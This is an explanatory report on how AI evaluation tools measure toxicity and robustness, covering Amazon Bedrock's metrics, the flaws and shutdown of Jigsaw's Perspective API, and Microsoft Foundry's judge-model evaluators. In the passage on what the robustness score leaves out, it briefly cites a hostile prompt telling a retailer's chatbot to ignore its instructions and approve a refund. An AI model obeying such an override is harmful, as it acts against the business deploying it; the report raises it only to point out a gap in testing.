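Bedrock defines toxicity the same way in all three task types that include it. An open-source classifier called Detoxify scores each reply from 0 to 1, and the metric is the average score. Such a classifier may not be a valid measure of toxicity. Separately, the choice of prompts can make the result uninformative even if the classifier is perfect.

For question answering, Bedrock scores the toxicity of replies to BoolQ, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. Schwöbel and colleagues tried this with seven models and found no significant toxicity in any of them, which is unsurprising because the questions cover innocuous topics such as ice sheets and vegetables. To see differences between the models, they had to use a subset of RealToxicityPrompts that earlier researchers had selected for provoking toxic replies. Scores on that subset, summed over seven categories of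 toxicity, ranged from 0.07 to 1.55. A team that ran only the default for question answering could report almost no toxicity for all seven models.

### Robustness as change after a typo

To measure robustness, Bedrock alters each prompt about five times and compares the new replies with the original one. It makes five kinds of change:

- putting all the text in lower case
- adding typos from neighboring keys
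- writing numbers as words
- capitalizing random letters
- adding or removing spaces

In an example from the fmeval paper, "A quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" becomes "W quick brmwn fox jumps over the lazy dig". A person could still guess the meaning, and the test is based on the assumption that a good model should be able to as well.

For general text generation there is no correct answer to compare with, so Bedrock uses the *word error rate*, a measure that speech-recognition researchers also use. It counts the words that someone would have to substitute (S), delete (D) or insert (I) to turn the first reply into the second, and divides by the number of words in the first reply (N):

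word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

If "this is a cat" becomes "this is a dog", one word in four has changed, so the rate is 0.25. The robustness score is the average rate over the altered prompts. According to AWS, a low score means the model is performing well.

The measure takes no account of meaning. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, first without and then with a typo.

| Reply to the original prompt | Reply to the prompt with a typo | Word edits | Word error rate |
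|---|---|---|---|
| the capital of France is Paris | Paris is the capital of France | 4 | 0.67 |
| the capital of France is Paris | the capital of France is Lyon | 1 | 0.17 |
| the capital of France is Lyon | the capital of France is Lyon | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, two insertions at the beginning and two deletions at the end turn one correct sentence into another. If the software treats "The" and "the" as different words, starting the first sentence with a capital adds a fifth edit and raises the rate to 0.83. In the second row, the typo causes a factual error, but the score is much better. In the third row, the model is wrong both times and gets a perfect score.

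Measuring consistency separately from correctness is legitimate, and a team that also looks at accuracy would notice the model that always answers "Lyon". The first two rows are harder to defend, because the consistency score is worse when the model's answer stays the same than when it changes.

For the other three task types, Bedrock measures how much the accuracy score changes. If s is the score on the original prompt and s₁ to sₖ are the scores on k altered versions, fmeval computes

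Δs = (1/k) Σᵢ |s − sᵢ|.

Bedrock then divides the average change by the original score and multiplies by 100. If the original F1 is 0.50 and the five altered prompts score 0.50, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60, the average change is 0.05 and the robustness score is 10%. The formula ignores the direction of each change, so the rise to 0.60 counts as instability. The average score falls by only 0.01, or 2%.

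Dividing by the original score also favors more accurate models. *Going beyond vibes*, an AWS walk-through from April 2025, shows results for five models on questions about a fictitious nonprofit. Multiplying each model's accuracy by its robustness percentage gives the approximate change in accuracy, if Bedrock calculates that percentage from averages for the whole dataset. It presumably does, because a percentage for each prompt would be undefined whenever the original reply scored 0.

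| Model | Accuracy (F1) | Robustness score (lower is better) | Implied change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.503 | 13.4% | 0.067 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.469 | 14.0% | 0.066 |
| Nova Lite | 0.414 | 15.4% | 0.064 |
| Mistral Large | 0.463 | 15.7% | 0.073 |
| Nova Pro | 0.388 | 21.8% | 0.085 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku is the most robust model by percentage drop in score, but Nova Lite's score changed the least in absolute terms. The top three models are so close that either order could be due to chance. Still, the ranking depends on whether the change is divided by the original score, which is not clear from the word "robustness". Weights & Biases, which sells evaluation software, decided against this kind of percentage drop for its own robustness test.

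### What the robustness score leaves out

Customers rarely ask the same question in the same words. One might write "Can I send these shoes back?" and another "What's your returns policy on footwear?" None of Bedrock's five changes produces a paraphrase, but other vendors do include them. IBM's *Natural Robustness metric* covers paraphrases as well as typos, punctuation and letter case. LatticeFlow AI's *Text Robustness* measures the share of replies whose meaning stays the same, so the two correct sentences about Paris would count as consistent. These tests need a way to judge whether two replies mean the same thing, which introduces errors of its own, whereas anyone can check a count of word edits by hand.

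Bedrock's robustness test also leaves out hostile prompts, such as a customer telling the retailer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and approve a refund. IBM measures resistance to deliberately harmful input with a separate metric, Adversarial Robustness, so readers can see that the two tests cover different risks. With Bedrock's single robustness label, a reader could take a good score for handling typos as evidence of security.

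A third omission is input unlike anything in the test, such as questions about a new product or messages in Spanish. Schwöbel and colleagues list as a limitation that fmeval supports only English out of the box. A model's response to random capitals in an English sentence about Wikipedia facts is weak evidence of how it would handle either kind of input.

Many models choose words partly at random, so they give different replies to the same prompt. AWS warns that repeated evaluations can therefore produce slightly different values. The published fmeval formula compares one original reply with the replies to altered prompts, so on its own it can't separate the effect of a typo from this variation. Suppose a model's replies differ by a word error rate of 0.40 when the prompt stays the same and 0.45 when it contains a typo. The typo accounts for roughly 0.05, but the formula returns 0.45. Running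 the unchanged prompt several times and subtracting the usual variation would correct for this. The problem is worst for long replies, which a model can phrase in many ways.

### What 100 old prompts can tell apart

AWS's *Evaluate the performance of an Amazon Bedrock model* presents evaluation results as a way to compare models and choose the one best suited to the user's needs. The size and age of the built-in datasets affect how well they serve that purpose.

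Bedrock uses only 100 randomly chosen prompts from each built-in dataset, according to AWS's *Using built-in prompt datasets in automatic model evaluation jobs*. If a model gets 90 of 100 right, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way.

Comparing two models on the same prompts is more precise, but not by enough to separate close competitors. Suppose one model gets 90 right, and another gets the same 90 right plus five more. This is the clearest possible lead of five points. Yet if the models were equally good, the chance that five disagreements would all favor the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, so the lead would not be statistically significant by the usual 5% standard. Differences this small are common between leading models, and a retailer could pay more for a model whose advantage came from a few quiz questions.

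Researchers released TriviaQA in 2017, T-REx in 2018, BoolQ and NaturalQuestions in 2019, RealToxicityPrompts in 2020 and BOLD in 2021. Bedrock's current models include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A prompt like "Berlin is the capital of" is very unlikely to distinguish between these two. Obscure items, such as which river a minor stream flows into, might still distinguish a large model from a small one by how much each has memorized. But all of this material has been public for years, much of it on Wikipedia, so contamination is a risk here too.

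F1 scores can stay low even when a test has become too easy. The reference answer to a BoolQ question is a single word, such as "True". A model that replies "True, garlic and onion belong to the same family" is right but scores only 0.22 because of the extra words. A sample report in the fmeval paper gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, an F1 of 0.09 on BoolQ, while one-word answers chosen by a coin toss would average 0.5.

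Models may score far apart on these datasets, but some of the difference will reflect how briefly they answer. A retailer that wants short replies could find that difference useful, although a word count would measure brevity more directly. Someone has to read the replies to find out whether a gap in scores reflects knowledge or style.

The small samples and old datasets matter less for detecting large failures. If a team changes a model's settings and its T-REx score falls from 95% to 60%, something has almost certainly gone wrong. A cheap, repeatable test is well suited to catching such faults, even if it can't identify the best of three strong models.

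### Amazon's case for a short menu

Schwöbel and colleagues explain why Amazon's library has so few tests. They aimed for simplicity, coverage, extensibility and performance. They wanted people without expertise in responsible AI to be able to evaluate a model, so they tried to condense the research literature into "a minimal set of evaluation with maximal coverage". They considered HELM's many scores extremely useful for researchers but possibly harder for other users to interpret.

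Schwöbel and colleagues credit HELM for one of their question-answering metrics and for the idea of testing whether typos reduce a model's performance. For robustness, HELM recorded a model's worst result across the altered prompts, whereas fmeval takes the average change. If a model answers the original prompt and four altered versions correctly but fails on the fifth, HELM's robustness score for that question is 0, while fmeval records a change of 0.2.

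Bedrock's menu is even shorter than the fmeval library's. For question answering, fmeval reports five metrics: exact match, a looser version of exact match, precision, recall and F1. Bedrock reports only F1. For summaries, fmeval has two measures of word overlap in addition to BERTScore. It also has a stereotyping test, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical of two sentences. Bedrock's automatic menu has no equivalent, possibly because many commercial models don't disclose these probabilities. As a result, Bedrock uses BOLD, which Amazon describes as a dataset for evaluating fairness, only to measure robustness and toxicity.

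In the trial with seven models, three had high recall but low scores on every other metric. When the team read the replies, they found that two of these models tended to repeat the question, including the instruction that valid answers were "True" or "False", so their replies contained the correct word. The third often answered "False True". Without the extra metrics, the team would have seen only low F1 scores, which don't indicate this kind of failure.

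SageMaker Clarify, which offered the broader fmeval tests through a graphical interface, closed to new customers on 30 July 2026. AWS's *Clarify availability change* recommends the fmeval library for models hosted on SageMaker, or Bedrock's evaluations as the managed alternative. New customers who want the broader menu now have to write Python code, while Bedrock's shorter menu still takes only a few clicks.

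### The effort of leaving the defaults

Amazon's strongest answer to complaints about the built-in datasets is that nobody has to use them. Schwöbel and colleagues included support for custom data and metrics because they expected users to have needs that existing benchmarks don't meet. The library's built-in question-answering test makes models answer from memory, so the team used this support to add reference passages to the prompts, imitating a system that looks things up. Scores rose by 15.6% on average. This version of the test is closer to the retailer's chatbot, which answers from help pages.

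AWS describes how to do the same on Bedrock. The retailer would write a file with a question and a reference answer on each line, upload it to Amazon's storage service, adjust the access permissions and select the file separately for accuracy, robustness and toxicity. AWS charges only for the use of the models, so the retailer would mostly be paying for staff time. If each reference answer took five minutes to write and check, 100 would take more than eight hours.

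This replaces the data but not the metrics. The retailer's F1 score would still be higher for the wrong answer "14 days" than for a polite sentence with the correct period. To change the metric, the retailer would need a different kind of evaluation, such as a job that uses a judge model. AWS's *Use metrics to understand model performance* says that these jobs can use custom metrics.

| | Built-in data and metrics | Own data, built-in metrics | Own data and metrics |
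|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 ready-made prompts per dataset | Staff write questions and reference answers | Staff write questions, and reference answers if the metric needs them |
| Scoring | Bedrock's formula for the task type | The same formula | Staff write instructions for a judge model or human reviewers, or write code with fmeval |
| Setup | A few selections and a place for results | Also a file in the right format and extra permissions | A different type of job, or a Python environment |
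| Running cost | Model usage | Model usage | Model usage, plus the judge model or the reviewers' time |
| Main remaining weakness | Questions unrelated to the product | Scores that depend on wording | Nobody has yet checked that the new metric works |

Human review is the most direct way to find out whether a reply would help a customer. In Bedrock's human evaluation jobs, one to three people rate each reply, according to AWS's *Review a human-based model evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock (console)*. If two reviewers each spent a minute on every reply, rating 100 replies from each of three models would take them ten hours in total, and they would have to repeat this for each new version of the chatbot. For chatbots that act on a customer's behalf, AWS has introduced a separate menu of 13 built-in evaluators, described in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026).

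The defaults are therefore much easier to use than the alternatives, but that doesn't show that customers use them or that they replace better tests. AWS reports that many organizations choose a model by reputation or past experience and judge its replies by instinct. If that is typical, Bedrock's menu often adds measurement where there was none. The claim comes from an AWS employee who advises customers and is recommending an AWS product, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

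Usage records would be better evidence, and AWS's *fmeval* library sends some to Amazon. According to its project page, the library tracks use of Amazon-hosted models by counting the connections users create to them. Amazon can tell from that count how many models people test with the library, but not whether they test them on T-REx or on their own customers' questions.

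## Perspective API: one company's toxicity score as the standard

Bedrock's toxicity metric uses Detoxify, a classifier trained on data from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Jigsaw also built its own classifier, Perspective API, to help websites moderate readers' comments, but for several years Perspective was the usual measure of toxicity in language models.

Perspective launched in 2017. A website sent it a comment and received, within about a tenth of a second, a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. By 2021 it processed 500 million requests a day, and its users included the New York Times and Vox Media.

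Hartmann and colleagues give several reasons for Perspective API's spread. Jigsaw launched it in the year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal posts, when demand for automatic moderation was growing. It was free, accepted text without preparation and eventually covered 18 languages. Google's name and an early collaboration with Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, gave it credibility. Once some researchers had published results with it, others needed it to compare their results. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this self-reinforcing effect is qualitative.

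### From comment sections to model benchmarks

Perspective became part of language-model testing through *RealToxicityPrompts*, a set of prompts published by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020). They wanted to know how often models produce toxic text and how much of it their training data contains. They used Perspective because they had at least 80 gigabytes of text to score, far more than people could read.

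RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective to score sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and picked 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. It cut each sentence in half, had models continue the first half 25 times, and scored the continuations with Perspective, counting a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. Even when the prompt was not toxic, GPT-3 had a 50% chance of writing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Few researchers could have scored that many continuations by hand, so here a ready-made metric clearly let researchers measure more.

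Gehman and colleagues also checked Perspective against their own judgment. Three of them rated 100 web documents and agreed with it 88% of the time. On 100 texts written by the model GPT-2, agreement was 80%. That gap could be chance in samples this small, but the correlation between their ratings and Perspective's scores also fell, from 0.83 to 0.65. Perspective seems to have been less accurate on machine-written text, the kind of text the benchmark uses it to score.

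HELM and Google's *GLaM* (2021) both adopted the prompts and Perspective, which *GLaM* introduces with the words "like the previous studies". Reusing a metric to keep results comparable is sensible, but it adds no evidence that the metric is valid.

### What 241 papers used it for

Hartmann and colleagues searched three catalogs of academic papers to find out how researchers used Perspective. They found 768 records, obtained the full text of 397 papers and kept 229. They added another 12 by tracing the origins of datasets. One researcher sorted the papers by hand, mostly from the passages that mentioned Perspective, and a language model's classification of the type of use matched the researcher's in 80.3% of cases.

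| Main use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to test or compare with others | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| The subject of a critique | 18 |

Of these papers, 140 used Perspective to measure toxicity. The review didn't count papers that measured toxicity in other ways, so it can't show what share of all toxicity evaluations relied on Perspective.

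Most of the 83 papers in the first row could not establish the validity of Perspective's scores. Some compared the scores with labels for hate speech or offensive language, which are different constructs. Toxicity labels, when used, usually came from Jigsaw's own annotation scheme. High agreement with those labels showed that Perspective had learned the scheme, but it did not show that the scheme captured toxicity.

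### The definition and the labels

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make people leave a discussion". By this definition, crude banter among friends who enjoy it isn't toxic, because nobody is likely to leave. But the instructions for labeling Jigsaw's training data used "or" instead of "and", so labelers could mark a comment toxic if it met either condition. The classifier therefore learned a broader category than the one in the definition given to users.

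It is also uncertain how often toxic comments drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. Toxic content therefore holds some readers' attention, though this doesn't refute Jigsaw's assumption, because reading a feed isn't the same as taking part in a discussion. The definition fits language models even less well, because when a model completes half a sentence from a web page, there is no discussion for anyone to leave.

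Jigsaw defined each of the narrower attributes in one sentence, but did not explain how they relate to toxicity or whether the list is complete. A benchmark that reports only the toxicity score combines swearing, threats and attacks on minorities in one number. The online retailer with the returns chatbot would want to treat these three very differently from one another.

### Text without context

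Perspective scored each text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. Without this context, a classifier has trouble telling an insult from a quotation of one. Hartmann and colleagues list studies in which classifiers wrongly flagged replies that condemned hate speech, and slurs that members of a group used about themselves. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that Jigsaw's published documentation omitted.

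RealToxicityPrompts makes this worse by scoring each continuation without its prompt. Suppose the prompt is "The senator apologized for calling her rival" and the model adds "a stupid, worthless liar". The full sentence reports an insult, but the classifier scores only the words the model added.

Adding the missing context may not fix this. Jigsaw's *Research* page describes a study in which seeing the previous comment changed some people's judgments of toxicity, but giving classifiers that comment did not make them perform better. Jigsaw and other researchers knew about the problem, and most classifiers of the period had the same limitation.

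### What a score of 0.9 means

Gehman and colleagues read a Perspective score of 0.9 as a 90% probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores, or adjusted them to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated, because Jigsaw made the adjustment on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. The two descriptions are compatible, since the scores could be accurate probabilities for that dataset and badly wrong for ordinary text, where toxic comments are much rarer.

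The size of the error depends on how rare they are. Let s be the score and π the actual share of toxic texts. If the score is accurate for the balanced dataset, and toxic texts are otherwise similar in both places, the probability that a text is toxic is

p = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)).

If 2% of texts are toxic, a text that scores 0.9 has about a 16% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.5 has a 2% chance. If a team flagged every text that scored above 0.5, many of those with scores near 0.5 would be harmless.

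The score also doesn't measure severity. A mild insult that almost everyone would recognize as rude can score higher than a veiled threat. When researchers average the scores, as Bedrock does with Detoxify's, the result looks like an amount of toxicity but is closer to the average likelihood that readers would find the text toxic.

Most researchers turned scores into yes-or-no labels by choosing a cut-off. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual range at 0.5 to 0.7, but also cites a study of ethnic insults that used 0.9. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) quotes Perspective's definition of toxicity but measures it with Detoxify, and counts posts above 0.82 as uncivil. That cut-off came from a manual check of posts, which is good practice. Jigsaw offered guidance, but many papers gave no reason for their cut-off, and some didn't report it.

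### Errors on incivility, dialect and language

Political scientists often used Perspective to measure incivility. In 2025, Bryan Gervais and colleagues tested its scores against human ratings of tweets by members of Congress. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective's best F1 score in that test, at any cut-off, was 0.33. A tool would get that score if it flagged 100 tweets, of which 33 were uncivil, and missed another 67 uncivil ones.

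Researchers who analyzed 1.3 million tweets found that incivility in Congress members' tweets rose by 23% between 2009 and 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The mean tweets are coming from inside the House* (2022). Hartmann and colleagues list this study among those that used Perspective's toxicity score to measure incivility without acknowledging the mismatch between the two. The rise may still be real. If Perspective made the same kinds of errors throughout the decade, it could have detected a trend while scoring many individual tweets wrongly. But the scores could also have risen because vocabulary changed, for example through more swearing, rather than because civility declined.

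*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) found a similar weakness using human ratings of three American television news programs, collected over a month. The raters saw significant differences in civility between the programs, but Perspective could not reliably tell them apart. Perspective also tended to score mentions of a group's identity as uncivil, which is a serious fault because American politics is often about groups.

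Jigsaw's own researchers had found that fault in an early evaluation, where they reported that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later studies found that Perspective also flagged African American English disproportionately. Outsiders could measure this bias but not trace its cause, because Jigsaw did not document who had labeled Perspective's training data or how.

Language affected the scores even when the meaning stayed much the same. Nogara and colleagues translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The median toxicity score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. Translation might have softened the tweets, so they also translated Italian tweets into English. The median change was 0.006 for Italian and 0.085 for German. A few exact values also accounted for more than 10% of scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, which suggests a fault in the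 model. On average, a moderator who relied on the scores would have removed four times as many tweets in German as in English translation.

Perspective could also score abusive text too low. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A company that compared its chatbot's toxicity across countries could have mistaken differences in the classifier for differences in the chatbot.

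### Silent changes to the scores

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, with good reason, since slurs and coded language change. But it gave users no version number to record and no way to keep using an earlier version. It announced some updates in an online group and warned that it could not announce them all.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old texts to measure how Perspective's ratings had changed. Perspective rated 21,744 prompts in the RealToxicityPrompts dataset as toxic in 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023. Pozzobon and colleagues describe this as a 49% fall, although their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 the other way. Of the 25,000 full sentences that originally scored at least 0.75, only about 5,000 still did.

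The change affected HELM because its team had scored each model when adding it to the ranking, so older models kept scores from an older, generally harsher version of Perspective. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs of all 37 models. On HELM's main toxicity metric, the fraction of outputs that score as toxic, 13 models got a different value and 24 changed rank.

| Model | Published toxic fraction | Rescored toxic fraction | Change in rank |
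|---|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001 | 0.107 | 0.090 | Up 12 places, to 23rd |
| text-babbage-001 | 0.104 | 0.095 | Up 5 places, to 27th |
| TNLGv2 7B | 0.096 | 0.096 | Down 2 places, to 32nd |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.101 | 0.101 | Down 3 places, to 34th |

The last two models lost places even though their own scores didn't change. The scores in the table were so close together that a difference of 0.017 moved text-curie-001 up 12 places. The original ranking had therefore exaggerated small differences even before Jigsaw retrained anything. The models at the top barely moved, so someone who wanted one of the least toxic models would probably have made the same choice.

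Comparisons of methods for making models less toxic were more vulnerable to changes in Perspective. Researchers often copied the scores of earlier methods from published papers and ran only their own method through Perspective. If Perspective had become more lenient in the meantime, the new method would look better even if it didn't reduce toxicity. One method, UDDIA, had a published average worst-case toxicity of 33.2%. A few months later, the same texts scored 23.6%.

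Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all outputs together and recording the date. For a ranking that keeps growing, they suggest rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever the maintainers add a model. If those scores change, the maintainers know to rescore the older models' outputs too. This takes little effort, but it only works if someone has saved the outputs.

### When the same tool filters and grades

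Some developers, including Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, have reported also using Perspective to remove toxic text from training data. If developers then use Perspective to grade the finished model, the evaluation becomes circular.

Suppose Perspective wrongly flags a harmless phrase common in African American English and misses a coded insult. A filter that uses Perspective removes the phrase from the training data and leaves the insult in, so the model rarely writes the phrase but sometimes writes the insult. When Perspective grades the model, the model gets a good score, partly because it rarely writes the phrase Perspective would flag and partly because Perspective misses the insult. The test also doesn't check whether the model understands the phrase.

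Gehman and colleagues' experiments contain a milder version of this. They trained GPT-2 further on web documents that Perspective rated as non-toxic, then used Perspective to measure the toxicity of its output. The chance of at least one toxic continuation from a non-toxic prompt fell from 48% to 23%. GPT-2 had learned to write text that Perspective scored lower, but readers might not have found it half as toxic, because the training could have reduced the features that Perspective overrates, such as swear words, more than toxicity itself.

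Filtering can still be worthwhile, and Perspective's agreement with human raters suggests that much of the improvement was real. But the final score needs an independent check, such as human ratings of a sample or a classifier with different training data. Hartmann and colleagues argue that circularity amplified Perspective's errors across the field. They cite examples and earlier studies but did not measure how much worse the resulting models were.

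### The case for Perspective

Jigsaw was unusually open for a commercial provider. It published descriptions of its models, advice on cut-offs, research papers and large datasets. When it found that its classifier scored comments as more toxic if they mentioned identity, it reported the problem and ran a public competition to reduce it. Hartmann and colleagues concede that this openness made Perspective's faults easier to find, and that nobody has comparable evidence about its closed competitors. The amount of criticism is therefore weak evidence that Perspective was worse than the alternatives.

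Other moderation services share many of Perspective API's faults. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial services with five million queries. All five missed implicit hate speech and flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

Perspective also outperformed most academic classifiers on realistic data. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 tweets from a single day, then tested how well classifiers ranked the hateful tweets above the others. Their metric, average precision, is 100% for a perfect ranking and about equal to the share of hateful tweets for a random one. That share was below 2% in every language and country. Perspective scored 37.7% in French and 10.1% in English, compared with 16.0% and 9.0% for the best open-source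 classifiers. In German it scored slightly lower than the best open-source classifier, 18.8% compared with 19.3%.

These results show that Perspective was a reasonable choice among weak options. They don't directly support the toxicity score in HELM, because Tonneau and colleagues used Perspective's separate score for identity attacks. The researchers also compared Perspective with general-purpose language models of only 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models of 2026. Hanley and Durumeric (2025) trained a classifier that beat Perspective's toxicity score on one of Jigsaw's datasets, so academic classifiers could outperform it at least on the kind of comments Jigsaw had collected.

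The strongest point in Perspective's favor may be its original purpose. A newspaper can use it to decide which comments a moderator should read first. If Perspective flags a harmless comment, the moderator loses a few seconds and publishes it anyway. In a benchmark, the same error counts toward the model's score, usually without anyone reading the text.

### After 31 December 2026

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool. Jigsaw accepted new usage requests until February 2026. It won't directly help users move to another service and refers them only to "various tools" that Perspective inspired.

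No single tool has replaced it. The main options differ in who decides what toxicity means and whether users can repeat a measurement later.

| Tool | Who defines toxicity | Can users keep the same version? |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Jigsaw, through its labeled data | Yes, by saving a copy of the model |
| OpenAI's moderation service | OpenAI, through 13 fixed categories | Not through the "latest" name, whose model may change |
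| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Whoever writes the policy in the prompt | Yes, if they save the prompt as well as the model |
| A general-purpose judge model | Whoever writes the prompt | Only while the provider offers that version |

Prompted models make it easier to measure the specific concept a researcher has in mind. The current version of *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025), for example, uses GPT-4.1 to score politicians' tweets for incivility from 0 to 3. Its prompt tells the model to ignore whether a claim is true, to score swearing for emphasis as only mildly uncivil, and to choose the lower score when unsure. Perspective's users could not give it such instructions. The full prompt, the exact model version and the date are public, so other researchers can criticize the definition and repeat the test while OpenAI still offers the model.

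Vendors now offer similar evaluators ready-made. Arize's *Toxicity* evaluator labels text as toxic if it is hateful, demeaning, abusive or threatening. This definition doesn't depend on whether anyone leaves a discussion. But the evaluator still judges each piece of text on its own, so a quotation could cause the same problem as before.

Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, collected between May and August 2026. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective, but not to score a new model's outputs, so nobody will be able to add a model to a Perspective-based ranking on equal terms after the shutdown. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's models and labeling instructions, which would solve much of this problem.

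### What Amazon's toxicity metric inherits

Perspective's shutdown won't stop Bedrock's toxicity metric, because Bedrock doesn't send text to Perspective. AWS's *Toxicity* guide describes the two toxicity classifiers in Amazon's fmeval library.

| Classifier | Role in fmeval | Training data for toxicity | From Jigsaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-unbiased | Default | About 160,000 Wikipedia discussion comments and about 2 million comments from news sites | Yes, both sets |
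| ToxiGen-RoBERTa | Alternative | Machine-generated sentences about 13 minority groups, some subtly toxic and some harmless | No |

AWS's guide to Bedrock reports doesn't name the version of Detoxify that the metric uses, but it is probably fmeval's default. The word "unbiased" in that version's name reflects the second Jigsaw dataset, which labels mentions of identity so that developers can test for the "I am a gay man" problem. Even so, Detoxify's documentation warns that the classifier may be biased against vulnerable minorities and tends to rate swearing as toxic whatever the author's intent.

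Bedrock recommends RealToxicityPrompts for general text generation, so Perspective scores also helped determine which prompts are used. A random sample of 100 prompts would contain about 22 toxic ones by Perspective's 2020 scores, but only about 12 by its 2023 scores.

The metric can still influence which model a company buys. In Schwöbel and colleagues' trial of seven models, an imaginary customer narrows the choice to two, one better at answering questions and the other with the lowest toxicity score. A real customer would need to read some of the replies scored as most toxic before giving up accuracy for a lower toxicity score. AWS warns that the scores may be biased or unreliable and says it provides the classifiers "for convenience only". Users of fmeval can switch to ToxiGen-RoBERTa, but they can't use their own classifier in the built-in toxicity evaluation.

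## Microsoft Foundry: quality scores given by a judge model

Bedrock's original metrics count matching words or run a fixed classifier. Most of Microsoft Foundry's built-in evaluators instead send the reply to a judge model. The judge can score "You can return it within 30 days" as right and "14 days" as wrong, which Bedrock's F1 score could not do, but the score then depends on the judge and its prompt.

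### The menu and the recommended bundles

In May 2026, Microsoft listed 33 built-in evaluators for Foundry in five groups.

| Group | Number | Examples | What produces the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General quality | 2 | Coherence, Fluency | A judge model that the user chooses |
| Text similarity | 6 | F1, BLEU, Similarity | Mostly formulas that count shared words |
| Retrieval | 6 | Groundedness, Relevance, Retrieval | Mostly a judge model |
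| Agents | 9 | Task Completion, Tool Call Accuracy | Mostly a judge model |
| Risk and safety | 10 | Violence, Hate and Unfairness, Code Vulnerability | Models that Microsoft hosts |

The retrieval group is for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which search a set of documents and give the results to a model to use in its answer. The online retailer's returns chatbot is a RAG system.

Microsoft also recommends a bundle of evaluators for each kind of application.

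| Application | Recommended evaluators | Does the team need to supply correct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| RAG | Retrieval, Groundedness, Relevance, content safety | No |
| Agents | Tool Call Accuracy, Task Adherence, Intent Resolution, content safety | No |
| Translation | BLEU, METEOR, Fluency, Coherence | Yes, reference translations for BLEU and METEOR |
| All | Hate and Unfairness, Sexual, Violence, Self-Harm | No |

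A team can run the RAG and agent bundles without first writing correct answers. The RAG bundle omits Response Completeness, which requires them. In a tutorial on RAG agents, Microsoft (2025) likewise presents Groundedness and Relevance as best practice before launch and reserves for advanced cases the search metrics that need labeled documents. The agent bundle omits Task Completion, although that evaluator doesn't need correct answers.

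The bundles are only advice, but Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents in code, has a default. According to Microsoft's *Evaluation*, it runs Relevance, Coherence and Task Adherence unless the developer chooses otherwise, and adds Tool Call Accuracy if the data describe the agent's tools. Groundedness is not on this list, although the Foundry portal preselects it. Two teams with the same chatbot could therefore measure different things because one worked in a browser and the other in Python.

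### From a data row to a score

To use Groundedness, the retailer uploads a file with one test case per row. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators* uses a returns policy as an example.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Query | A customer's question about returns |
| Context | The store's policy: a full refund for anything sent back within 30 days, provided the customer has the original receipt |
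| Response | A reply that gives the 30-day limit and mentions the receipt |

The software inserts these fields into a prompt for the judge. Microsoft publishes one such prompt in *GroundednessEvaluator.cs*, part of its .NET evaluation library. Foundry's prompt may be worded differently, but it has the same label and 1-to-5 scale.

The .NET prompt defines groundedness, describes each of the five scores with two examples, and then presents the retailer's row. The judge must reason step by step, give a very short explanation and finish with a whole number, putting each part between tags so the software can extract the number. The library sets the judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Microsoft tuned the prompt for GPT-4o and warns that results can be especially poor with smaller models.

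The library has two versions of the scale, and the choice between them depends on whether the row includes the customer's question.

| Score | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrelated to the question or the documents | Unrelated to the documents |
| 2 | On the right topic but doesn't answer the question | Contradicts the documents |
| 3 | Tries to answer but includes incorrect information | Accurate but adds unsupported details |
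| 4 | Correct but incomplete | Omits essential details |
| 5 | Correct and complete | Fully supported and complete |

The reply in the example leaves out the full refund, so a strict judge might give it a 4. Foundry would still report a pass, because the default pass mark is 3.

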